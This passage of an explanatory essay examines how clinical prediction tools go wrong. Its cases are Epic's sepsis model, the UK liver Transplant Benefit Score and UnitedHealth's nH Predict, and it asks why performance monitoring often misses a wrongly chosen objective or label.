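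One weakness of the study is that doctors were receiving the alerts. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They tested the new version on 198,494 encounters at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston, and repeated the Michigan test of timing. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89. It did not fall when they left out scores recorded after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they left out those recorded after a lactate order. They concluded that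 performance had not significantly worsened, which seems a little generous, though 0.75 is still far better than the old version's 0.47.

The headline figures also make the new version look slightly better than it is. More than two-thirds of the Boston encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with a severe infection. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The first Michigan studies included only hospitalized patients, so comparing their results directly with the newer ones could mislead.

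False alarms remain common. At the four health systems, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospitalisations and found that the AUROC depended heavily on how they counted predictions. It was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, as most studies do, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately, which is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift.

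The new label still has part of the old problem, because a patient counts as having sepsis under Sepsis-3 only if they had a culture and antibiotics as well as failing organs. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their study therefore leaves out anyone with sepsis whom nobody treated. Among patients who were eventually treated, the new version seems to warn of sepsis before doctors act, often by an hour or more. Researchers do not yet know whether it would find the patients everyone missed, and they could learn this only by having clinicians review the records of patients who were never treated.

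In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new version for live predictions. More than 100 were still using the original.

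## What if the objective is the one the institution chose?

The manufacturer of the cost-based care-management score was willing to try a better label. But a tool can do roughly what its owner wants while patients complain that it works against them. This has happened with two tools that device law does not cover. The UK has used one since 2018 to rank people waiting for a donated liver. Two large US insurers have used the other to predict how long patients will need nursing care, and families say that the prediction determines when payment stops.

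### A liver score that looks five years ahead

In late 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, set up a working group to compare ways of choosing who gets a liver. According to its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. At the time, livers went to regional transplant centres, which ranked their own patients by need. The group recommended offering each liver to the patient who would gain most from it.

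Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the resulting Transplant Benefit Score in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. It combines two statistical models. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list without a transplant, and the other predicts how long the same patient would survive with the liver on offer. The score is the second prediction minus the first. The models use 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood results and type of disease, and six about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. If the surgeon declines, the offer goes to the patient with the next-highest score.

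The score applies mainly to non-emergency adult patients, and only to livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. Livers from donors whose circulation has stopped go to transplant centres, where doctors choose the recipient.

Both models count survival only over the next five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose this period because they had data for it but not for longer ones. The table shows how the limit affects two invented patients.

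| Expected survival | 30-year-old | 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, without a transplant | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| Next five years, with a transplant | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| **Gain that counts towards the score** | **2 years** | **3.5 years** |
| Whole life, without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Whole life, with a transplant | 30 years | 13 years |
| **Gain over a whole life** | **27 years** | **12 years** |

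The 65-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain more than twice as many years of life. The younger patient starts at a disadvantage because she would probably survive longer without a transplant. She can't overcome it because the 25 or so years she might live after the fifth year aren't counted.

The limit also makes the second model nearly redundant. Most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant, so that figure hardly distinguishes between them. The score therefore mostly measures how soon each patient would die without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues find this ironic, since survival after the transplant was supposed to be the main reason for replacing the old system.

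In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group told officials that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". Narayanan and colleagues could not find out why the warning had no effect.

A longer horizon would change the ranking, but it might not put the youngest patients first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* used longer follow-up to compare US patients who had a transplant with those who didn't. A transplant added an average of 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.7 for older patients. The youngest group gained less than the middle groups partly because they lived longer without a transplant. The averages also cover only a limited period, so they probably still understate what young people gain.

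### What the critics found

The first published criticism, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), was mainly about cancer. It reported that the waiting-list model predicted longer survival for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. The developers had fitted separate equations to the two groups, using different data, so nobody could see the anomaly by reading either set alone. For about three years, patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the score.

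According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues argued in a reply in *The Lancet* that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This may explain the pattern in the data, but not why adding cancer to a patient's record should lengthen her predicted survival.

NHS Blood and Transplant had already found a sign of trouble in its own monitoring of the scheme. Its report on the first 30 months showed that fewer patients were dying or becoming too ill for a transplant soon after joining the list, except among those with liver cancer. It updated the score's estimates in October 2022, five months before the critics' letter. Neither side wanted a score that treated cancer as a favourable sign, so this was simply an error to correct.

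The same update left the five-year limit in place. In 2024 several of the critics modelled the scores of 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease assessed in Edinburgh. They used real ages and blood results, and representative synthetic data for other details. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker on standard measures than those aged 25 to 49, but their median score was 1,317 days, compared with 706 for the younger group.

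Nearly all of that gap came from the first model. It predicted that the older patients would survive a median of 263 days without a transplant and the younger ones 861. After a transplant, the predictions were almost equal, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. If the 861-day prediction is right, younger patients can wait longer, and the argument is about what the score should count. If it is too high, the score also rests on a factual error. The researchers suspected that biases in the waiting-list data made such predictions less accurate, but they could not determine by how much from their study.

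The modelling suggests that many younger patients would need a severity score above 60, which counts as highly urgent, to have a good chance of an offer. Some older patients could have the same chance with a score below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were, but the modelling suggests that this is a little too strong.

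Waiting times are consistent with this. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 172 days on average, roughly 40 days longer than those over 60, according to agediscrimination.info. The gap later grew to 156 days.

The *Financial Times* investigation, published in November 2023, centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. Narayanan and colleagues recount that she learned by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. Her liver doctors knew little about the score and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, she was repeatedly told she wouldn't understand.

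She worked it out using an online calculator built by the team of Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and one of the critics. Such a calculator can expose a bias because the user can change the age and leave everything else the same.

### Did the scheme do what it was meant to do?

The scheme did well at first by the measures its designers chose. In its first 27 months, 3% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within three months of joining the list, compared with 5% before. Within six months the figures were 5% and 8%. The rate fell in every age group. The critics accept that death rates became similar across ages. Allen and colleagues, who include the scheme's designers, also found that survival after a transplant did not get worse.

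The improvement has since become less clear. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the waiting list ranged from 6% to 12% depending on the year, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The pandemic disrupted some of those years. How much the score contributed to the early improvement is also hard to tell, because the UK began sharing livers nationally at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that most of it came from national sharing or a better measure of need.

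The evidence supports both the claim that fewer people died waiting in the early years and the claim that younger patients now wait much longer. Whether the score has the wrong objective depends on what we want it to achieve. If the first duty is to prevent deaths on the list, the liver should go to the patient who would die soonest without it, who is often older. If the aim is to save as many years of life as possible, a five-year limit is a poor proxy. NHS Blood and Transplant promises progress on both aims in its *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

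Other people want the score to count things it leaves out. Trivedi said his patients found the age gap especially unfair because younger people were more often born with liver disease, while older patients more often developed it through drinking or other habits. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups asked for quality of life to count, and included testimony from people who had waited years. One had planned how to end their life if things got worse. A patient who is too ill to work but unlikely to die soon gets low priority under any score based only on survival.

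These arguments have had some effect. In May 2023, after the 2022 update, NHS Blood and Transplant stopped counting being in hospital in part of the score. A formal review followed in 2025. *NLOS*, the response from the charity PSC Support, reports that the review's draft recommended a simpler score based on need, which could include quality of life, and recommended against using age as an unadjusted factor. The draft also recommended an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. Basing the score on need would replace the original objective of greatest benefit.

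The charity was alarmed to read in the same draft that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe appears to be the co-author of the 2023 critique. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked most patients by the Transplant Benefit Score.

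### Predicting when nursing care should end

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover people on Medicare. After a hospital stay, a plan may pay for a patient to recover in a nursing home. The government's payment for each member is largely fixed, so the plan itself pays for every extra day.

The best-known tool in this area is nH Predict, made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Potter is a critic of the industry, and much of his account relies on the families' complaint and on reporting by the news site STAT.

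Even an accurate estimate can do harm if an insurer uses it as a limit. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but half need 12 days of care and half need 28. A tool that predicts 20 days for each of them is right on average. But if the insurer stops paying after 20 days, 50 patients each lose coverage for eight days of care they need.

The records would then show stays of 12 and 20 days, an average of 16. A model retrained on them would predict 16 days, and if the insurer enforced that limit too, the average would fall to 14. At each step, the prediction would look better supported because the insurer had made the stays match it. It is unclear whether naviHealth ever retrained its tool on stays it had helped shorten.

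How staff used the estimate therefore matters more than how accurate it was. STAT obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. The target would be less strict if staff could balance one patient's long stay against another's short one. Either way, it rewarded staff for matching the prediction, and a patient's slow recovery would look like the employee's failure.

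### What the appeals can tell us

The case that has drawn the most attention concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued in November 2023.

They allege that about 90% of the refusals based on nH Predict were reversed when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients did so. Many reports call the first figure a "90% error rate". At these rates, if 10,000 patients are refused, 20 appeal and 18 win. Those appeals are weak evidence about the other 9,980 refusals. If all of those were correct, the error rate would be 0.18%, and if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it would be 90%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to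 appeal, so the true rate is probably below 90%, but nobody outside the company can say how far below.

In 2023, Medicare Advantage plans as a whole refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation. Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of those refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals. The figures cover many kinds of care, and many of the refusals may have involved no algorithm. Still, the high success rate among so few appeals is a good reason to check a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged.

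### The company's answer and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff and families plan a patient's care, and coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, but the court dismissed only part of it. UnitedHealth then filed an answer with 23 defences, including that federal law overrides the claims and that patients had not used up their appeals, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), a filing by the families' lawyers.

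In February 2025 the judge let the families pursue claims for breach of contract, as Clough (2025) reported in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*. He held that Medicare law blocked several of their other state-law claims. He later confirmed that the surviving claims cover only breaches of the plan's written terms, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025).

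The families argue that those terms said clinicians would make coverage decisions. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the court has let them investigate how the tool worked because the dispute is about whether the insurer kept that promise. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. These include internal records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

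No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced clinicians' judgement or whether any patient lost care because of it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action on behalf of other members. The parties can gather facts until March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

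A win for the families might not answer the second question. They argue, among other things, that members overpaid for plans that did not deliver the promised review by clinicians. On that theory, they could recover part of their premiums without proving that any particular stay was too short.

Humana, which also used naviHealth's tool, faces a class action over very similar allegations. Cigna is fighting a separate lawsuit over a system called PxDx, which allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. PxDx did not predict how long patients would need care, so the allegations against Cigna differ from those about naviHealth's tool.

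### Why the sponsor's own monitoring looks reassuring

When the institution has chosen the objective, its staff will usually monitor progress towards it. NHS Blood and Transplant tracked deaths on the waiting list, and the early results were good for most patients. A naviHealth manager who compared patients' lengths of stay with the predictions would have been pleased to see them match. Neither measure would have shown that achieving these results left some patients worse off.

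Misallocated livers are also hard to detect because a liver that goes to the wrong patient still helps that patient. If a 65-year-old receives a liver that would have given a 30-year-old many more years, the hospital will record a successful transplant. If the younger patient later dies waiting, her doctors will record a death from liver disease. Total deaths can fall while one group does worse, so a check on total deaths would miss the harm to that group.

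In both cases, the people who noticed were outside the institution or on the losing side of its decisions. For livers, a patient group objected before the scheme began, academics re-analysed the score years later, and a newspaper brought the issue to a wider public. For nH Predict, journalists obtained internal documents and families went to court. Patients could help more in these cases than with the pain alert, because someone still waiting for a liver, or who has just lost coverage, knows that something has gone wrong for them. But they still needed a calculator or a leaked target to connect the problem with a tool.

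Evidence can settle part of each dispute. Researchers can test whether a score with a five-year limit maximises years of life, and the Edinburgh modelling suggests that it does not. A court can establish whether UnitedHealth relied on clinicians or on a prediction to decide when to stop paying. But patient data cannot show how many extra days of waiting for a 30-year-old are worth one fewer death among 65-year-olds. NHS Blood and Transplant at least stated its aims, consulted patients and published results that critics could use against it. An insurer that never says how it weighs a day of care against its cost gives outsiders much less to test.

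## Can performance monitoring reveal a wrong objective?

Performance monitoring means repeatedly measuring a deployed model's accuracy, calibration or inputs. It is good at finding drift, but it can usually reveal a wrong objective only if someone compares the model's output with something other than the label it learned to predict.

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care monitors its AI systems. Staff check that the software is running and that changes to other hospital systems haven't disrupted it. They also check that it stays accurate as patients and clinical practice change, and that it still benefits patients and clinicians. Each monitoring plan lists what to measure, when to review the results, who must act on them and what that person should do.

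A score that predicts cost instead of illness could pass the software and accuracy checks for years. The benefit check is more likely to expose it, but only if the hospital defines benefit as something other than lower spending. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that one hospital often has conflicting definitions of success.

### What hospitals and vendors measure

| Measurement | What staff look at | Change it is built to detect |
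|---|---|---|
| Input drift | Whether incoming data still resemble the training data | New types of patient, new equipment, a broken data feed |
| AUROC | Whether patients with the outcome still rank above those without it | A weaker ability to tell patients apart |
| Calibration | Whether predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs | Predicted risks that have become too high or too low |
| Alert rate | How many alerts the tool produces per day or per patient | A sudden change in patients or data, or an unmanageable workload |
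| Overrides | How often clinicians dismiss or ignore the tool | Advice that clinicians no longer find useful |
| Subgroup results | The same figures for women, older patients and other groups | A problem that the average hides |
| Control chart | Any of these figures over time, with limits based on normal variation | A shift too large or too persistent to be chance |

Input checks and alert counts produce results quickly because they don't depend on what happens to the patient. Measuring AUROC and calibration takes longer because it requires patient outcomes. For example, nobody can test a prediction of readmission within 30 days until the 30 days are over.

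Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) describes the type of decline these measurements should catch. Researchers took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on later patients. Its AUROC fell from 0.73 to below 0.60 by the end of 2015. The model increasingly flagged patients who never developed sepsis and missed others who became seriously ill.

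Alert rates can change much faster. In the first wave of COVID-19, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported so many of them, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The nurses' complaints prompted the study, which found that sepsis scores had also risen at many other hospitals. People had therefore noticed the change before anyone counted the alerts.

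### Faults that monitoring has found

Hospitals can only analyse what they have recorded, and many do not record each prediction a model makes. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose a standard format for such records, called MedLog, in *A global log for medical AI*. Each record includes the model's inputs and output, who used the model and, where possible, what happened to the patient. They tried MedLog in four deployments, and the logs revealed several faults.

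Mount Sinai in New York logged 2.9 million predictions by an Epic model that estimates which patients will miss their appointments. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 32% of patients would miss them, but 59% did. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so this error had almost no effect on the overall figures. The model also ranked patients less accurately during heat waves, storms and floods. These are ordinary performance faults, and monitoring found them because it was easy to record whether each patient came.

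BEACON, at the University Hospital of Bern in Switzerland, had a fault closer to a wrong objective. The system warns intensive-care staff that a patient's circulation or breathing may be about to fail. Noori and colleagues logged its predictions for 212 patients, one every five minutes. Among predictions made in the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last blood test for lactate was less than two hours old, and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

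Noori and colleagues conclude that BEACON partly uses a recent test as a sign that doctors are worried. Researchers suspected the same kind of shortcut in Epic's sepsis model. A doctor might find a falling score reassuring when it only means that nobody has tested the patient for a day.

BEACON's developers had looked for this problem before deployment and found only a minor effect, but they had left out moments when blood pressure or lactate measurements were missing, which is when the shortcut matters most. The standard accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem either. BEACON's AUROC for circulatory failure was a respectable 0.87 in men and 0.81 in women. The low scores may even have been well calibrated, because most patients who haven't been tested for a day are probably stable. Researchers found the fault because the logs showed how old each test was and because they already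 suspected that this might matter.

Noori and colleagues also used the Bern logs to track the difference in AUROC between men and women with CUSUM, a control chart that adds up deviations over time so that a small but lasting change eventually crosses a warning line. The total briefly crossed the line in early February 2026. They think the alarm probably reflected the small number of patients in each 18-day period rather than a real change, since only 64 of the 212 patients were women.

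Overrides are harder to interpret. In Ho Chi Minh City, a model used signals from wearable sensors to warn that patients with tetanus were getting worse. As the disease worsened, clinicians more often agreed that the alerts were correct, but they also ignored more of them, perhaps because they already knew how ill the patients were. So a high override rate can mean that a tool's alerts are correct but redundant, and clinicians may rarely override a tool even when its output is systematically biased.

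### Why perfect accuracy can hide a bad label

Let *Y* be the label, *Y\** what the patient needs, and *f* the model's prediction, all on the same scale. For any patient:

*Y\** − *f* = (*Y\** − *Y*) + (*Y* − *f*)

The left side is the error that matters to the patient. A monitoring team that compares predictions with labels measures only the last term, *Y* − *f*. If the model predicts the label perfectly, that term is zero, but the error for the patient is still *Y\** − *Y*. The team's figures don't depend on the size of that error.

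More data on inputs, predictions and labels would not reveal a wrong objective. Two hospitals could have identical records of all three even if the label matches what patients need at only one of them. Any statistic calculated from those records would have the same value at both hospitals.

An invented example shows how this can affect patients. Suppose a patient's need is the dollar value of the care they ought to receive in a year. Patients in groups A and B are equally ill, but those in group A receive all the care they need, while those in group B receive 70% of it, perhaps because they live further from a clinic. A model predicts each patient's cost exactly, and patients with a predicted cost of $8,000 or more join a programme that gives them extra help.

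| Need | Cost in group A | Joins the programme? | Cost in group B | Joins the programme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0 | No | 4.2 | No |
| 8 | 8.0 | Yes | 5.6 | No |
| 10 | 10.0 | Yes | 7.0 | No |
| 12 | 12.0 | Yes | 8.4 | Yes |

Patients in group A join at a need of 8, while those in group B have to reach about 11.4 (8 ÷ 0.7). Yet the model's measured error is zero in both groups, so checking each group separately doesn't reveal the difference. The model doesn't need group membership as an input, since past spending could provide enough information.

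The team might notice that fewer patients from group B join. If need is spread evenly between 0 and 20 in both groups, 60% of group A would join but only 43% of group B. But the same costs would appear if group B's patients were healthier and received all the care they needed. The team can't tell from the cost records which explanation is right, so it would need evidence about how ill the patients are.

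Control charts can also miss a fault that was there on the first day, because staff usually base the limits on the tool's own past results, which already include the effects of that fault.

Monitoring can even lead staff to make things worse. Suppose a clinic closes and group B's patients now receive only 50% of the care they need. Their costs fall below the predictions, so the team sees that the model has become less accurate and retrains it on the new costs. Measured error returns to zero, but patients in group B now need to reach 16 before they can join.

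The Medical Device Manufacturers Association told the FDA that "locked" models, which don't change after release, may carry lower risk and not need monitoring after sale, according to MedTech Dive. That view underestimates drift, because patients and practice can change even if the model doesn't. Locking a model also preserves any wrong objective it had at release.

People often treat bad labels as a problem to solve before sale. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, Price (2026) lists "problematic choices of outcomes or data labels" among the early developer errors that FDA review should ideally address, but he adds that it doesn't always do so. The cost-based score never went through FDA review, so monitoring by its users was one of the few remaining chances to find the problem.

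### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

So far, the predictions in these examples have not affected the label. In practice, clinicians act on a prediction, and their actions change the outcome that the monitoring team later compares with the prediction.

Doctors can make a useful model look inaccurate by acting on its warnings. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose it correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids, and prevent half of the cases. Only 20 patients develop low blood pressure instead of 40, so the model appears to have predicted twice the true risk.

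A hospital might then switch off a tool that was helping. Or it might retrain the model on the new data, and similar patients would get a predicted risk of 20%. If the alert threshold is 30%, doctors will no longer be warned about these patients, and the cases they had been preventing may return. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow a tool's advice. If clinicians usually follow it, a fall in measured accuracy may be a sign of success.

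The opposite distortion is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, using a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But radiotherapy works best on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

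The table adds invented numbers. Each group has 100 patients, and radiotherapy does nothing for those with slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: alive after six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive after six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUROC goes up even though twenty more patients die within six months. The model always ranked patients with fast-growing tumours lower, and now that they die sooner, the two groups are easier to tell apart. Someone who looked only at the AUROC would think the model had improved.

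Calibration would reveal the change at first, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive for six months and only 20% do. But the usual remedy for poor calibration is to update the model with recent data. The updated model correctly predicts 20% survival, so its calibration is perfect. The lower figure also makes the treatment look even more futile for these patients, though half of those who would have survived with it are now dying.

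The same thing can happen without retraining if the model starts out too pessimistic. Suppose its developers had trained it at a hospital that never gave radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours. It would predict 20% survival for these patients, and the prediction would come true once doctors acted on it. Testing the model on the new hospital's own patients before anyone used it would have shown that 40% were surviving.

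Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result about calibration. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, then either it hasn't changed anyone's treatment or the changes didn't affect the outcome. Steady calibration is therefore not evidence that a tool is helping patients. The proof covers a simple case where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. They leave the more complicated models used in practice to future work. In their simulations, harmful models of this type appeared even when treatment effects were not extreme, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

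A rising AUROC can be a good sign. If a hospital had treated nobody and then began treating the patients with the best outlook, a rise would mean that those patients were benefiting. To interpret the AUROC, staff need to know who received treatment before and after the model was deployed.

Even a correct prediction can stop doctors from learning. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that acting on a prediction sometimes changes only how the outcome comes about. For example, a patient may die after doctors withdraw treatment, but she would have died even if they had continued it. Her record looks the same as that of a patient the treatment would have saved.

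Patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast are one possible source of evidence. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that large datasets might make it possible to identify these patients, and that developers could give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions had influenced. These patients' outcomes would need careful interpretation, because doctors who ignore a forecast often have a reason to think the patient will do better.

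Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a randomised trial the best test. Researchers give the model to some clinicians but not others, then compare how the two groups' patients do. BEACON is in such a trial, in which parts of the intensive care unit take turns using its alerts. The researchers will compare deaths within 28 days and the severity of organ failure, neither of which depends on whether BEACON's predictions looked accurate.

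### How many hospitals check their models?

The best national figures come from a survey of US hospitals reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The survey found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024. The table covers those hospitals.

| Check in 2024 | Did it for at least some models | Did it for all or most models | Didn't know |
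|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. In an earlier study, Nong and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Those figures are close to the 2023 results for "all or most models", so comparing them with the 82% and 74% would wrongly suggest that checking had surged.

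The "don't know" answers are striking because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone checks the models for bias, it is hard to see who would act on the results.

Hospitals were more likely to test models they had built themselves than models from their electronic records vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Yet records vendors' models were the most common type in 2024, when 80% of the hospitals that used predictive AI had them and 50% had some of their own.

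The survey also provides little information about the quality of the checks. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes common practice as manual, sporadic and based on averages. The published survey results don't show what hospitals compared their models with. A hospital could have tested the cost-based score only against actual costs, separately for Black and White patients, and truthfully reported that it had checked for both accuracy and bias.

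The Institute for Healthcare Improvement says most health systems lack the staff or money to monitor patients' outcomes comprehensively. MedTech Dive reports that hospitals and medical groups told the FDA that manufacturers should monitor AI devices, while device companies opposed new requirements that would apply to every product. The American Hospital Association suggested that the agency focus on diagnosis and treatment rather than decision support or administrative tools. That would leave out tools like Practice Fusion's pain alert and the cost-based score.

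### When monitoring would expose a bad label

A hospital can find a bad label by comparing the model's scores with a measure of need from another source. In the example of groups A and B, staff could take patients from each group with a predicted cost of 8 and compare their blood pressure, kidney function and number of illnesses. Those in group B would be sicker on these measures. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with the cost-based score in much the same way, using data that a hospital already had.

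The other measure doesn't have to be perfect, but it mustn't share the label's errors. Suppose the hospital estimates need from the illnesses in patients' records. The records capture all of the need in group A but only 85% in group B, whose patients see doctors less often. At a predicted cost of 8, recorded need would be 8 in group A and about 9.7 in group B. The recorded gap is half the true gap but still large enough to raise questions. If the records captured only 70% for group B, recorded need would be 8 in both groups, and the check would seem to confirm that the model was fair.

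Laboratory results can have the same weakness, because they exist only for patients who were tested. Staff could instead measure need directly in a sample of patients, for example by examining all of them regardless of their scores. This costs more, but the measurement doesn't depend on who got care.

Staff also have to divide patients in a way that exposes the problem. Hospitals usually record age, sex and race, but a label may work badly for patients who live far away or speak little English. In Bern, the problem showed up when recent blood tests were compared with old ones, rather than when types of patient were compared.

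If a tool favours drug A equally in every group, comparing the groups will show nothing unusual. Staff would have to compare its users' prescribing with that of similar doctors who don't use it, as Li and Zhou did for Practice Fusion's alert. A difference in prescribing doesn't show whether patients are worse off, so staff would also have to compare the patients' outcomes.

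## How much harm must occur before outcome data show it?

Comparing patients' outcomes with and without a tool works well for finding out whether it causes unusual injuries. But detecting a small rise in a common outcome, such as death in hospital, can take tens of thousands of patients, and hundreds may be harmed before the rise is detectable.

### Why a rare injury stands out

Suppose two tools each harm five patients in every 1,000. The first plans radiotherapy and causes a spinal injury that otherwise almost never happens. The second ranks seriously ill patients for intensive care and raises their death rate from about 10% to 10.5%.

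After using the first tool on about 1,260 patients, a hospital has a 95% chance of having seen at least three of the spinal injuries. Three would probably prompt an investigation, because doctors expect none.

Among 1,000 patients, about 105 would die with the second tool, compared with 100 without it. But chance alone could easily produce anywhere from about 81 to 119 deaths without the tool, so nobody could tell from the total that the tool had caused five extra deaths, or identify which patients died because of it.

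Adverse-event reports, which Price notes record only individual failures that somebody has recognised, therefore suit the spinal injuries far better than the extra deaths.

### How many patients a comparison needs

Statisticians usually fix two error rates before they compare groups. Testing at the 5% level means that if the tool has no effect, there is a 5% chance of a false alarm. A power of 80% means that if the tool does cause a rise of the stated size, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. The number of patients needed in each group is then roughly:

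*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the rate without the tool and *p*₂ the rate with it. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance.

For a rise in deaths from 10% to 10.5%, the calculation goes as follows:

- The first part is 2.8², or about 7.85.
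- The part in brackets is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.105 × 0.895, or about 0.184.
- The difference is 0.005, and its square is 0.000025.
- So *n* is 7.85 × 0.184 ÷ 0.000025, or about 58,000.

The hospital would need data on 58,000 patients with the tool and another 58,000 without it to have a four in five chance of detecting the rise in deaths. By then the tool would have caused about 290 deaths.

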